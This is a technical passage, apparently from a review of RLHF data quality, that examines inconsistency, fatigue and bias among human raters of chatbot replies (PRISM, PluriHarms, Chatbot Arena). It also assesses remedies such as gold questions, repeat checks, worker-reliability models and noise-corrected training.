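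Ghafouri and colleagues called a worker inconsistent if the worker scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In the most striking case, a worker gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

Both counts include differences that a careful worker could have intended. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and only 44 of those came from the same model. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them, one request was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of comparisons differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

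An appendix gives a far higher figure for PRISM, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs inconsistent (55%) rather than 136 of 683 (20%). PRISM's design may explain the difference. Each of its 8,011 conversations began with up to four replies to one message, and pairing those replies gives up to about 48,000 comparisons in total. If the appendix matched the prompts but not the replies, most of its inconsistencies are just people preferring one answer to another.

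Some of the 44 strictest cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as ratings made on different occasions, may come from workers who saw two identical replies at once. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that after the opening message PRISM workers rated two replies from the same model at every turn. Several of the published examples read like later turns, such as one in which a user thanks the chatbot for its advice. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), scores also bunch at 50, where the slider stayed if nobody moved it. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues published include a 50, among them the greeting. In those four, the worker may have scored one copy of the reply and ignored the other, rather than changed their mind.

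In their own check, the PRISM researchers had found another 44 instances in which one person rated identical replies, mostly from closely related models within a single conversation. The median gap between the ratings was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. When different people rated the same reply, their scores spanned 35.4 points on average. The average gap in the cases Ghafouri and colleagues studied was similar, at 35 points, but only because they had excluded every gap below 15. They acknowledge that, because they examined only inconsistent cases, they can't say how often consistent ratings also lack a real opinion behind them.

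PRISM's models were also instructed to keep replies under 50 words, partly to limit worker fatigue. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how consistently people judge long replies, which they may be tempted to skim.

### Less consistent workers and the majority label

Ghafouri and colleagues also wanted to know whether inconsistent workers change the majority's verdict. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so they used another measure for this. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each worker and theme

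inconsistency = V(theme) / V(random)

V(theme) is the variance of the worker's ratings within the theme. V(random) is the average variance of equally large groups drawn at random from all of that worker's ratings. A result near 1 means the worker's ratings within a theme were no more alike than ratings drawn at random. Most workers scored below 1 on average, so their ratings had some structure.

Workers above the median on this measure rated harm 13.2 points lower on average than workers below it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent workers reversed the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

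But the measure can make careful workers look inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of every severity, from harmless questions about how a lock works to demands for help with a burglary. A worker who rates the lock question 10 and the burglary demand 90 looks less consistent than one who rates both 80. Strict workers may also look consistent because their ratings cluster near 100, where there is little room to vary. Part of the 13.2-point gap could therefore come from how the study defined inconsistency.

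The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. It comes from a simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues of panels of five workers. Compared with panels drawn from all workers, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when only the more consistent workers could take part, and on 11 when only the less consistent could. The two counts add up to 18.7% of 150, so the 18.6% may combine the changes from two opposite filters, though the paper doesn't say so.

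Flips should be unusually common in this dataset, because 64% of its requests came from the middle of the range of harm. If 55% of workers consider a request harmful, a majority of a random panel of five will call it harmless 41% of the time, even without a filter.

These results don't show which labels were right. People disagree about how dangerous it is to answer a borderline request, and the stricter workers may have noticed real risks or been too cautious. The results also don't show that a trained model would behave differently. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered labels, and describe the effect on one as an open question.

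### Whether inattention explains it

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone can't explain these results. PluriHarms included three attention checks, which told workers to choose a rating within a given range, and Li and colleagues excluded the 8 of 108 workers who failed any of them. The remaining workers also rated clear-cut requests sensibly, averaging 92 for plainly harmful ones and 7 for plainly harmless ones. Yet some of them gave very different ratings to requests that differed only in wording.

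Three checks are a weak filter, because a worker who answers one item in ten without reading it would still pass all three at least 73% of the time. The three pairs of requests they considered equivalent are better evidence for their argument.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm rating for each | Workers whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
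| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Workers who sometimes moved the slider at random would have done so on the harmless questions about executives too. Random moves on about 4% of ratings would produce the 5% in the first row and slightly smaller shares in the other two rows. They therefore can't explain most of the large differences over the app and the reactor.

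Skimming could still explain the inconsistent ratings of reworded pairs. A worker who glances at a request and reacts to an alarming phrase will get the clear-cut cases right and the technical ones wrong. This would affect reworded pairs but spare unambiguous items, a pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues say inattention shouldn't produce. The average rating also fell by 15 points between the two versions of the reactor item, so many workers may have seen a real difference where the researchers saw none.

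For PRISM, the argument relies on how the researchers classified the 44 cases. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", meaning the worker had no real opinion to express, and 14 to be preferences made up on the spot. They counted four as failures of the rating process and one as a genuine but unsettled view. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content did. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inattention can't easily explain such a neat pattern.

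But the method partly produces this pattern. One of the coding questions was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and the answer for greetings was no. Bored workers might also pay the least attention to greetings. The researchers attribute some cases to careless reading, including one in which a chatbot repeated the user's message and the worker scored the two identical copies 47 and 1. They acknowledge that they can't tell from a rating what the worker was thinking, and that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

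### Why low agreement is ambiguous

Most projects never give a worker the same item twice and instead report agreement between workers. Early rates were modest, ranging from about 60% among the researchers on a summarization project to 72.6% among InstructGPT's screened workers. If ties are ignored, the InstructGPT rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, compared with 0.59 for the Google workers who picked the best of five summaries.

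More recent agreement figures are no higher. In MultiPref, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other on only 28% of the pairs. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tried to rule out carelessness as an explanation. They recruited four computer science students with a keen interest in language technology, gave them unlimited time, and let them ask questions. The students compared answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance. It was low even when one model was much stronger than the other.

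These rates come from different tasks with different numbers of options, so they don't show a trend. A single rate also doesn't show what caused it. The table describes three imaginary workforces with about the same agreement rate as InstructGPT's.

| Cause of disagreement | Agreement between workers | Same worker asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| On every pair, 84% of workers prefer one output and 16% firmly prefer the other | 73% | Always gives the same answer |
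| 54% of pairs are so close that everyone picks at random, and the rest are obvious | 73% | Same answer 73% of the time, with changes only on close pairs |
| Everyone would agree, but each worker guesses on 32% of labels | 73% | Same answer 73% of the time, with changes on all kinds of pair |

Asking the same worker about the same pair twice separates differences in taste from carelessness and hard pairs. Checking which pairs get different answers the second time then helps to separate hard pairs from carelessness, although tired workers probably guess more on hard pairs, which makes the two causes harder to tell apart.

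PRISM offers a little evidence for real differences between people, since scores for the same reply varied far more between workers than within one worker. Some of that variation is only a difference in leniency, which would cancel out when a worker chooses between two replies. Each worker's repeated scores also came mostly from a single sitting, so they can't rule out later lapses in attention.

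### Careless votes on a public comparison site

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models publicly. Visitors get free access to the models but no reward for voting carefully, so Zhao and colleagues asked what would happen if some of them clicked at random.

Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced a share of them with random ones. With 10% replaced, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. This was a simulation, and the researchers say they cannot estimate how many real votes are careless.

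The changes in rank look like chance, since the model that rose five places with 10% random votes had fallen two places with 5%. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, and with so few votes, some random clicks can easily reorder models that are close in quality. With enough votes, random clicks would mostly preserve the order.

Votes that consistently favored particular models had a larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues instead gave 10% of the votes to the model they were tracking, each of the three models rose by at least four places. They were simulating deliberate cheating, but a shortcut such as always picking the longer reply would also keep raising the same models.

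### Voters who become harder to please

The closest thing to a test of worker tenure also comes from Chatbot Arena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions never changed, so updates could not explain a shift in the votes on a given pair of models. Voters could choose a reply, call a tie or say that both replies were bad.

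When the same two models were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs of models had plenty of votes in both years, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The trend remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts and for changes to the website.

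New arrivals explain only part of the rise. Among voters Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter. It rose by 2.30 points when they compared a voter's verdicts on the same pair of models more than a month apart. Voters who joined later were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month, even on their first recorded vote. A developer that replaced all its workers would therefore not get the old standard back.

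Experience also seemed to matter. Within the same calendar month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both replies. But this is a comparison between different people, and those who vote often may have been more critical from the start.

Choices between the two replies were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over time. Chen and colleagues point out that this share should have moved towards 50% if voters had become less attentive. The result is reassuring for preference labels, because they record which reply was chosen, not whether either was good enough.

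The flat trend in the stronger model's share of votes is weaker evidence against attention decay than it seems. If guesses replaced an extra 10% of the votes, that share would fall by only 1.65 points, to about 64.9%. The 95% interval for the change over the period runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points, so the data can't rule out an increase in guessing of about 11 percentage points. Voters may also have started to reject both replies on the hardest pairs, which would make the remaining choices easier and could hide some extra guessing. The trend pools all voters, so it doesn't show how each person's choices changed with experience.

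Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their standards or read more closely and noticed more faults. Closer reading would be the opposite of attention decay. They tested whether seeing a strong model made a voter harsher on the next vote and found that it didn't. At Bing, by contrast, the first rating of a session influenced several later ratings.

Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers who can leave whenever they like, so contractors with deadlines and guidelines may not change in the same way. The identifiers come from network addresses, so a whole office may share one identifier and one person may have several.

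### The missing test for fatigue within a session

None of these studies compares a worker's choices at the start of a session with the same worker's choices at the end, so the gap that Kaufmann and colleagues noted in 2023 remains. AI companies and their vendors may have made this comparison privately.

PRISM shows why a simple comparison of early and late labels would be misleading. Average scores rise after the first turn of a conversation, but by then the worker has chosen a favourite among four models and sees only that model's replies. A fair test requires a record of who gave each label and when, and the items must come in an order unrelated to their quality.

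| Public data | Worker identity | Timing or order | Repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena log of 1.8 million votes | Identifier based on network address | Timestamp for each vote | Same pairs of models, mostly with new prompts |
| Arena release of 55,000 votes with text | None | None | None by design |
| PRISM | Worker identifier | Turn within a conversation | A few by accident |
| PRISM-X | Linked to the same people in PRISM | Four topics, in random order for each person | Same people two years later, in new conversations |
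| PluriHarms | Each worker's ratings of all 150 requests | Random order for each worker | Seven pairs of similar requests |

The large Arena log comes closest to what researchers need. They could count each voter's votes since the last long break and check whether the stronger model wins less often as the count rises. The log includes the length of both replies, so they could also check whether voters favour the longer one late in a session. It doesn't include the text, so they couldn't check whether a voter had missed a factual error. Long sessions are rare, with fewer than four votes per identifier on average. The most active 1% of identifiers cast about 275,000 votes, 22% of those Chen and colleagues studied, and a test would have to rely mainly on these votes.

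PluriHarms and PRISM-X might suit smaller tests if researchers can recover the order in which each person saw the items. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the order was random, so late items were no harder on average than early ones. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had 530 people each compare four models on four topics, so researchers could check whether people's choices were less predictable on their last topic than on their first.

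A test on paid RLHF work would need more data than outsiders usually have. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* lists time on task, breaks, workload, and what the worker had read beforehand as usually missing. Without a record of breaks, a researcher can't tell the fortieth label of a long sitting from the first label after lunch. Without workload data, a worker who has just finished six hours for another client appears rested. Vendors that track their contractors' time by the minute probably already have much of this information.

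## Detecting and correcting the errors

A developer can guard against inattention without knowing how common it is. But a remedy that averages out random guesses may not reduce the errors caused by a shortcut that many workers share, so the choice of remedy depends on which error concerns the developer most.

| Remedy | Can reduce or reveal | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Several workers per pair | Unrelated slips | Shortcuts the workers share |
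| Gold questions | Workers who guess often | Skimming on close pairs |
| Hidden repeats for the same worker | Guessing | Any shortcut the worker applies consistently |
| Reliability estimates | Labels from workers who stand out | Errors of the majority |
| Noise-corrected training | Shrunken score gaps | Length bias, which it slightly enlarges |
| Session caps | Errors late in a session | Fatigue from other work |
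| Shuffled items and sides | A steady advantage from order or position | Random error in single labels |
| Reference pairs for every group of workers | Shifts between sessions and groups | The shift itself, until the developer acts on it |
| AI labels | Lapses of attention | The AI model's own biases |

### Several workers per pair

Suppose three workers label the same pair of replies, each picks the worse reply 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or if all three are (0.2³ = 0.8%). A majority vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, at three times the price. Five workers would cut it to 5.8%.

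If labelers get 20% of pairs wrong because they all trust the same long, confident reply, a majority vote is still wrong 20% of the time. Voting can also strengthen a shared habit. When the longer of two equally good replies wins 60% of individual labels, it wins 64.8% of three-person votes, and the false gap between their scores grows from 0.41 to 0.61. A developer can avoid that increase by training on all three labels instead of only the majority label.

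Extra labels on the same pair may also be a poor use of money. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) simulated 4,000 labels on 100 objects from workers who were right about two-thirds of the time. With one label on each of 4,000 pairs, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 85% of the objects' pairs correctly. This fell to 80% with ten labels on each of 400 pairs, and to 75% with twenty labels on each of 200. A reward model also combines evidence across pairs, so the same probably holds for preference data. Repeated labels are more useful for measuring agreement between workers and for test sets, where each item has to be right.

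### Gold questions

Few pairs in preference data are clear enough to serve as gold questions, and a worker who "fails" a less clear one may just have different taste. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds that gold questions should look like the rest of the work, or workers will be careful only when they recognise one.

They use an existing reward model to find candidates, picking the pairs where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and suggest that human experts then filter the list. For the 10% of pairs with the most extreme predictions, the reward model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. One of the six contains ratings by GPT-4, so agreement on that dataset is weak evidence about people.

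This method has a weakness if the reward model already has a length bias. Its most confident predictions will be for pairs in which the better reply is also much longer, so a worker who always chooses the longer reply will pass. The experts should therefore look for pairs in which the shorter reply is plainly better.

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 workers on Prolific to compare disguised gold questions with open attention checks. Each worker chose the safer of two replies in nine tasks, two of which were gold questions. Half the workers saw gold pairs that looked like all the others, while the rest saw the same pairs with a note identifying the task as an attention check and giving the reply to select. Everyone received a fixed payment and could earn a bonus of half that amount by answering both gold questions correctly. The table shows accuracy on the other seven tasks.

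| Type of gold question | Workers who got both right | Workers who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled as an attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of check picked out the more accurate workers, and the disguised kind appeared to do so better. But the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, and with 45 workers per group and seven tasks each, chance alone would typically move that difference by five points or more. Liu and colleagues report no significance test. The labelled checks were also slightly unfair. One told workers to select a reply explaining how to hurt a former partner on social media, although the task was to choose the safer reply, so a conscientious worker could have failed it.

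The experiment had no group without gold questions, so it can't show whether either kind made people more careful. Two of every nine labels it paid for added no new data. That share would fall in a longer job, but two questions are too few to judge a worker by, since someone who guesses every time has a 25% chance of passing both. Liu and colleagues recommend a pool of between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because workers can learn to recognise a small set.

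Even with ten gold questions per worker, a developer would catch mostly the worst cases. Someone who guesses on a fifth of labels would get one in ten wrong on average, while a careful worker who honestly disagrees with 5% of the gold answers would average one in twenty. If the developer dismissed people after a single mistake, about 65% of the partial guessers and 40% of the careful workers would be gone after ten questions.

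### Expert audits and hidden repeats

A developer can instead have an expert relabel some of a worker's pairs, or show the worker some pairs twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare the two with a simple model. A worker reads a pair carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin. Each check then succeeds, meaning that the two labels match, with probability

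(1 + cη) / 2

The constant c measures how much a check reveals about the worker's care. For an expert audit, it depends on how clear the pairs are. If 80% of careful people prefer the same reply, and the expert is just as likely to prefer it, c is 0.36. A fully careful worker would then match the expert 68% of the time, and a worker who guesses on a fifth of labels would match 64.4% of the time. Telling those two workers apart, with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other, takes about 1,900 audited pairs.

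For hidden repeats, c depends on how consistently a careful worker repeats the same choice. If such a worker does so 95% of the time, c is 0.9, and about 110 repeats are enough. But the search raters who saw near-copies of the same pages changed about 20% of their choices. If careful workers change 20% of theirs, about 530 repeats are needed.

Liu and colleagues used real preference data to calculate the minimum number of audits any expert-based test would need, even one given the true share of people who prefer each reply. For three of the four datasets, the minimum was between 100 and 500 audits per worker. If a worker labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to check a large part of the week's work, and the researchers point out that a company able to afford this could have the experts do the labelling. Repeating a pair takes only one extra label from the worker.

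The comparison favours repeats because inattentive workers in the model choose at random. But a worker who always chooses the longer reply gives the same answer both times and looks careful. A worker who always clicks on the left also passes, unless the software swaps the sides the second time. Workers may also remember long replies and repeat their first choice without rereading. Repeats therefore mainly detect guessing, and a developer needs gold pairs or experts to detect shortcuts.

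### Paying for care

*How Humans Help LLMs* also uses a principal-agent model from economics to examine how a company might base pay on such checks. The company (the principal) offers a contract, and the worker (the agent) then chooses how much care to take. Care takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. The company can see how many checks succeed but can't observe care.

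Suppose a worker is paid in proportion to the share of checks passed, and working on a batch with care level η feels to the worker like losing 50η² dollars. The worker adds care until the burden of a little more equals the extra pay it brings.

| Pay for passing every check | c | Care the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | any | 0 |
| $100 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| $200 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| $200 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
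| $500 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

With the less informative check, the company has to put 2.5 times as much money at stake to get the same care from workers. It can lower the base pay to compensate, but most people dislike gambling with their income and will want extra pay for the risk. Better checks are therefore worth money to the company.

Many companies would find it simpler to pay a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a certain number of checks. Extra care then benefits workers most when they are near the threshold, so in the model they settle slightly above it. Liu and colleagues proved that, as checks are added, proportional pay approaches the company's ideal result faster than a threshold bonus does. Once there are many checks, going from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall from that ideal to about 25% of its original size with proportional pay, and to about 44% with a threshold bonus.

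These results come from mathematics and simulations, and there is some evidence that real workers behave differently. In the Mechanical Turk experiment described earlier, a stricter threshold on gold questions mainly made people leave. The model also assumes that workers choose how careful to be and stay equally careful throughout the batch. A bonus might persuade a bored worker to concentrate, but it can't do much for one who didn't sleep the night before. If the company pays for consistent answers to repeated pairs, workers can earn the full amount by always choosing the longer reply.

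### Estimating each worker's reliability

When several workers have labelled the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each worker is without knowing the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for doing this. They designed it for medical records, where nobody may know a patient's true condition. The method starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then calculates how often each worker departs from those answers, uses these error rates to re-estimate the answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

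Suppose the method has estimated that one worker is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first chooses A and the others choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so A is right with a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote.

The method assumes that every item has one true answer, that workers make their mistakes independently, and that each worker's error rate stays the same. Preference data can break all three assumptions. If most workers choose by length, the method's starting guess will also be based on length, and it will rate those workers as reliable and the careful ones as poor. A careful worker with unusual taste also gets a low rating for disagreeing with the majority.

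#### Reliability in paired comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues adapted the idea to comparisons with a model called Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability q for each worker to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = q σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) σ(r(B) − r(A))

A worker with q = 1 follows the ordinary formula. At q = 0.5, the labels are coin flips and have no effect on the scores. At q = 0, the worker reliably chooses the worse item, so the model reverses the labels. A worker who guesses on a fifth of the labels has a q of 0.9.

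Chen and colleagues tested this on 12,728 judgements from 624 workers, who decided which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT's ordering matched the passages' known reading levels for 69.8% of pairs, and the ordinary model's for 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair beforehand lowered the figure to 66.9%.

Modelling each worker's reliability improves accuracy only slightly when most workers are decent. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model was right on 79.01% of pairs, and the best reliability model on 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove bad workers. When the researchers added enough simulated spammers to make up 44% of the workforce, the ordinary model got much worse, while the best reliability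 models held up well. The extra computation took seconds, so the main added work is recording who gave each label.

Their own model instead represents reliability as the multiplier β in σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). This suits a worker who has trouble seeing differences between replies, but it describes inattention less well than Crowd-BT does. Suppose a worker chooses the better reply 74% of the time on a pair where careful people do so 80% of the time. On a pair so clear that careful people get it right 99% of the time, Crowd-BT predicts that this worker will be right 89% of the time, while the β model predicts 97%. A worker who isn't reading makes mistakes on easy pairs too, as Crowd-BT predicts.

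FactorBT, an older model that Shejole and colleagues describe, addresses shortcuts more directly. It assumes that a worker sometimes compares the items and otherwise follows an irrelevant feature, such as position on the screen. It then estimates how strongly each worker does so. This works for position because nobody has a good reason to prefer the left-hand reply. A developer could use length as the feature, but some people want detail, and the developer can't tell them apart from people who aren't reading by looking at the labels alone.

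Labels alone also can't show which end of the scale is better. If the model reverses every score and every worker's reliability, it fits the data equally well. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues where workers were right only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 11% of pairs correctly when it started by assuming that every worker was reliable. Five gold pairs per worker raised this to 90%. Most workforces are much more accurate than that, but a reversal would be serious in RLHF because, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out, a system trained on the reversed reward would pursue the opposite of what people wanted.

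#### When workers leave early

All of these methods need a fair number of labels per worker. On the 2017 marketplace, people who worked for a single day completed about 18 task instances. If a worker gets 80% of 18 labels right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%, even if the developer knows all the answers. After 2,100 labels, roughly the average for the marketplace's most persistent group, the margin of error is under two percentage points.

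Shejole and colleagues simulated the same problem by dividing 25,000 comparisons among more and more workers, from 500 (50 comparisons each) to 8,000 (about three each). Every method got worse, and Crowd-BT did so much faster than their own method. One-day workers did so little of the work on the 2017 marketplace that poor estimates for them would have done little harm there. The problem is worse when a vendor replaces a whole team, because the developer then has no history for any of the new workers.

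A pair of chatbot replies may also get only one label, whereas the face and reading studies compared the same items many times. The developer then has to judge a worker against the reward model's predictions, which may already reflect the majority's habits.

#### Reliability that changes over time

A fixed reliability score can't represent a worker whose accuracy changes during the day. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) presents a method that estimates each worker's changing accuracy without gold questions. The method tracked true accuracy well and outperformed having everyone label every item and taking the majority vote.

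Models of this kind usually assume that accuracy drifts gradually, so recent labels are better evidence of a worker's present state than old ones. This assumption fits slow fatigue better than a sudden lapse or a recovery after a lunch break. Relying on recent labels also worsens the shortage of data. An estimate from a worker's last 20 labels has a typical error of about nine percentage points, and for pairs of long replies those labels may represent more than an hour of work. Using the last 200 labels cuts the error to about three points, but they could span more than a day's work.

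A developer can avoid this problem by pooling labels from many workers. With 1,000 sessions, the average accuracy of the fortieth label has a typical error of 1.3 percentage points, provided the developer has known answers for those items. The developer could then tell whether workers get less accurate during a session, but not which workers do. Because some workers stop before their fortieth label, the developer should compare each fortieth label with earlier labels from the same session.

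### Correcting the training loss

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change how the reward model learns from them. Liu and colleagues list three approaches: filtering out suspicious labels, smoothing the labels, and using loss functions that allow for errors.

A corrected loss reverses the arithmetic of guessing. If a share ε (epsilon) of labels points the wrong way at random, the true preference is

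(recorded preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, where a fifth of the labels were guesses, ε is 0.1 and the formula turns the recorded 74% back into 80%. In training, the same correction applies to the loss for each label:

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss that error-free labels would have given. The method in *Provably Robust DPO* works this way.

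However, the developer has to know ε. If the developer assumes 0.2 when the true value is 0.1, the formula turns the 74% into 90% and makes the reward model much too confident. The formula also increases the bias when workers take a shortcut, such as choosing the longer reply. If the longer of two equally good replies has won 55% of labels, a correction with ε = 0.1 raises that to 56.25%, so the false advantage for length grows from 0.20 to 0.25.

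Label smoothing is a more cautious method that might treat each recorded choice as only 90% certain, which stops training from pushing any score gap beyond 2.20. This limits the damage from a single bad label, but it also imposes the same ceiling on score gaps that workers' guessing does. Filtering usually removes labels to which a model assigns a low probability. Many of those will be mistakes, but others will come from careful people who noticed something the majority missed.

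### Arranging the work

Some errors are easier to prevent than to correct. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing work for all the systems under comparison at the same time, mixing topics within a session, showing each system equally often on each side, and perhaps limiting how much one person labels in a session or a day. They proposed these measures after seeing the biases at Bing but didn't test how well the measures work.

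Balanced placement takes almost no extra work, but it turns the bias into random error instead of removing it. In the test with the green page, a page that hardly anyone could read would still get 26.5% of the preferences if the sides were balanced.

Mixing topics has the same effect on anchoring and other influences from recent items. It may also slow workers down, because complex tasks in earlier experiments were less demanding when they followed other tasks on the same content.

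Session caps would probably reduce rating errors only slightly. At Bing's average drift, ratings in a four-hour session would average about 2.2 points above their starting level, compared with 0.5 in a one-hour session. A one-hour cap would therefore reduce the average drift by less than two points, and the hour of the day could shift ratings far more than that. Much of the drift also cancels out when workers choose between two replies. The English mammogram readers stayed accurate through long sessions. A cap could still help people who read long replies late at night, but nobody has measured the benefit for preference labels. It would also require hiring and training more workers, and those who reach the limit may move to another client's project.

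Thomas and colleagues also suggest normalising for differences between workers, for instance by subtracting each worker's average score from their ratings. This helps when workers rate each response separately, but not when they choose between two responses.

### Reference pairs across sessions and groups

Their suggestion to give different batches some of the same items is more useful for preference data, especially when workers leave. A developer can mix a fixed set of reference pairs, with the same replies and guidelines, into every round. If new workers choose differently on these pairs, the difference can't come from improvements in the chatbot.

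The set should include clear pairs, close ones, and pairs in which the shorter reply is better. The software should place them at random points in each session, so that some workers see a pair early and others see it late. More mistakes on clear pairs late in a session would suggest guessing, while a late shift towards long replies would suggest that workers are using length as a shortcut. If a new group already differs from the old one in its first hour, taste or training is a more likely cause than fatigue.

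The number of labels needed depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. In the earlier example of turnover, the longer reply's share fell from 58% to 46%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer needs about 270 labels from each group, or 2.7% of a batch of 10,000. Detecting a shift of three points would take about 4,300 from each group. These figures are valid only if the labels are independent, so the labels should come from many workers, since 270 labels from six workers would mostly reflect those six people.

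Reference pairs only measure a change in workers' choices. The developer must still decide whether the new workers are careless or have a reasonable preference that the old ones lacked, and may have to ask the new workers why they chose as they did.

### AI labels as a substitute or a check

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a developer can keep the same version for as long as the project lasts. This removes attention decay and turnover, but the judge's errors are more uniform than a crowd's. If it overrates long, heavily styled answers, as Microsoft AI's judges did, it will do so on every batch, and asking the same model three times won't help much. Switching to a new judge can also shift all the labels at once, much as replacing an entire workforce would.

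A better use of AI may be to check human labels. Suppose a worker is right on 80% of pairs, an AI judge is right on 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 71% of pairs, and about 96% of those shared answers will be right. The developer can send the other 29% to a second worker and accept that person's choice. The final error rate is 8.8%, slightly lower than with a majority vote among three workers, and each pair needs an average of 1.29 human labels instead of three.

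Reviewing only the pairs on which the worker and the AI judge disagree saves work, but it misses the mistakes they share. If both wrongly favour the longer reply, for example, nobody looks at the pair again. Labels that a worker has copied from a chatbot will also tend to pass. If the developer then dismisses workers who often disagree with the AI judge, those who remain will increasingly share its biases, and their labels will be less useful for correcting it.

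A developer can look for such shared errors by sending a random 5% of the agreed pairs to a careful reader with plenty of time. In the example above, that would add fewer than four labels for every 100 pairs.
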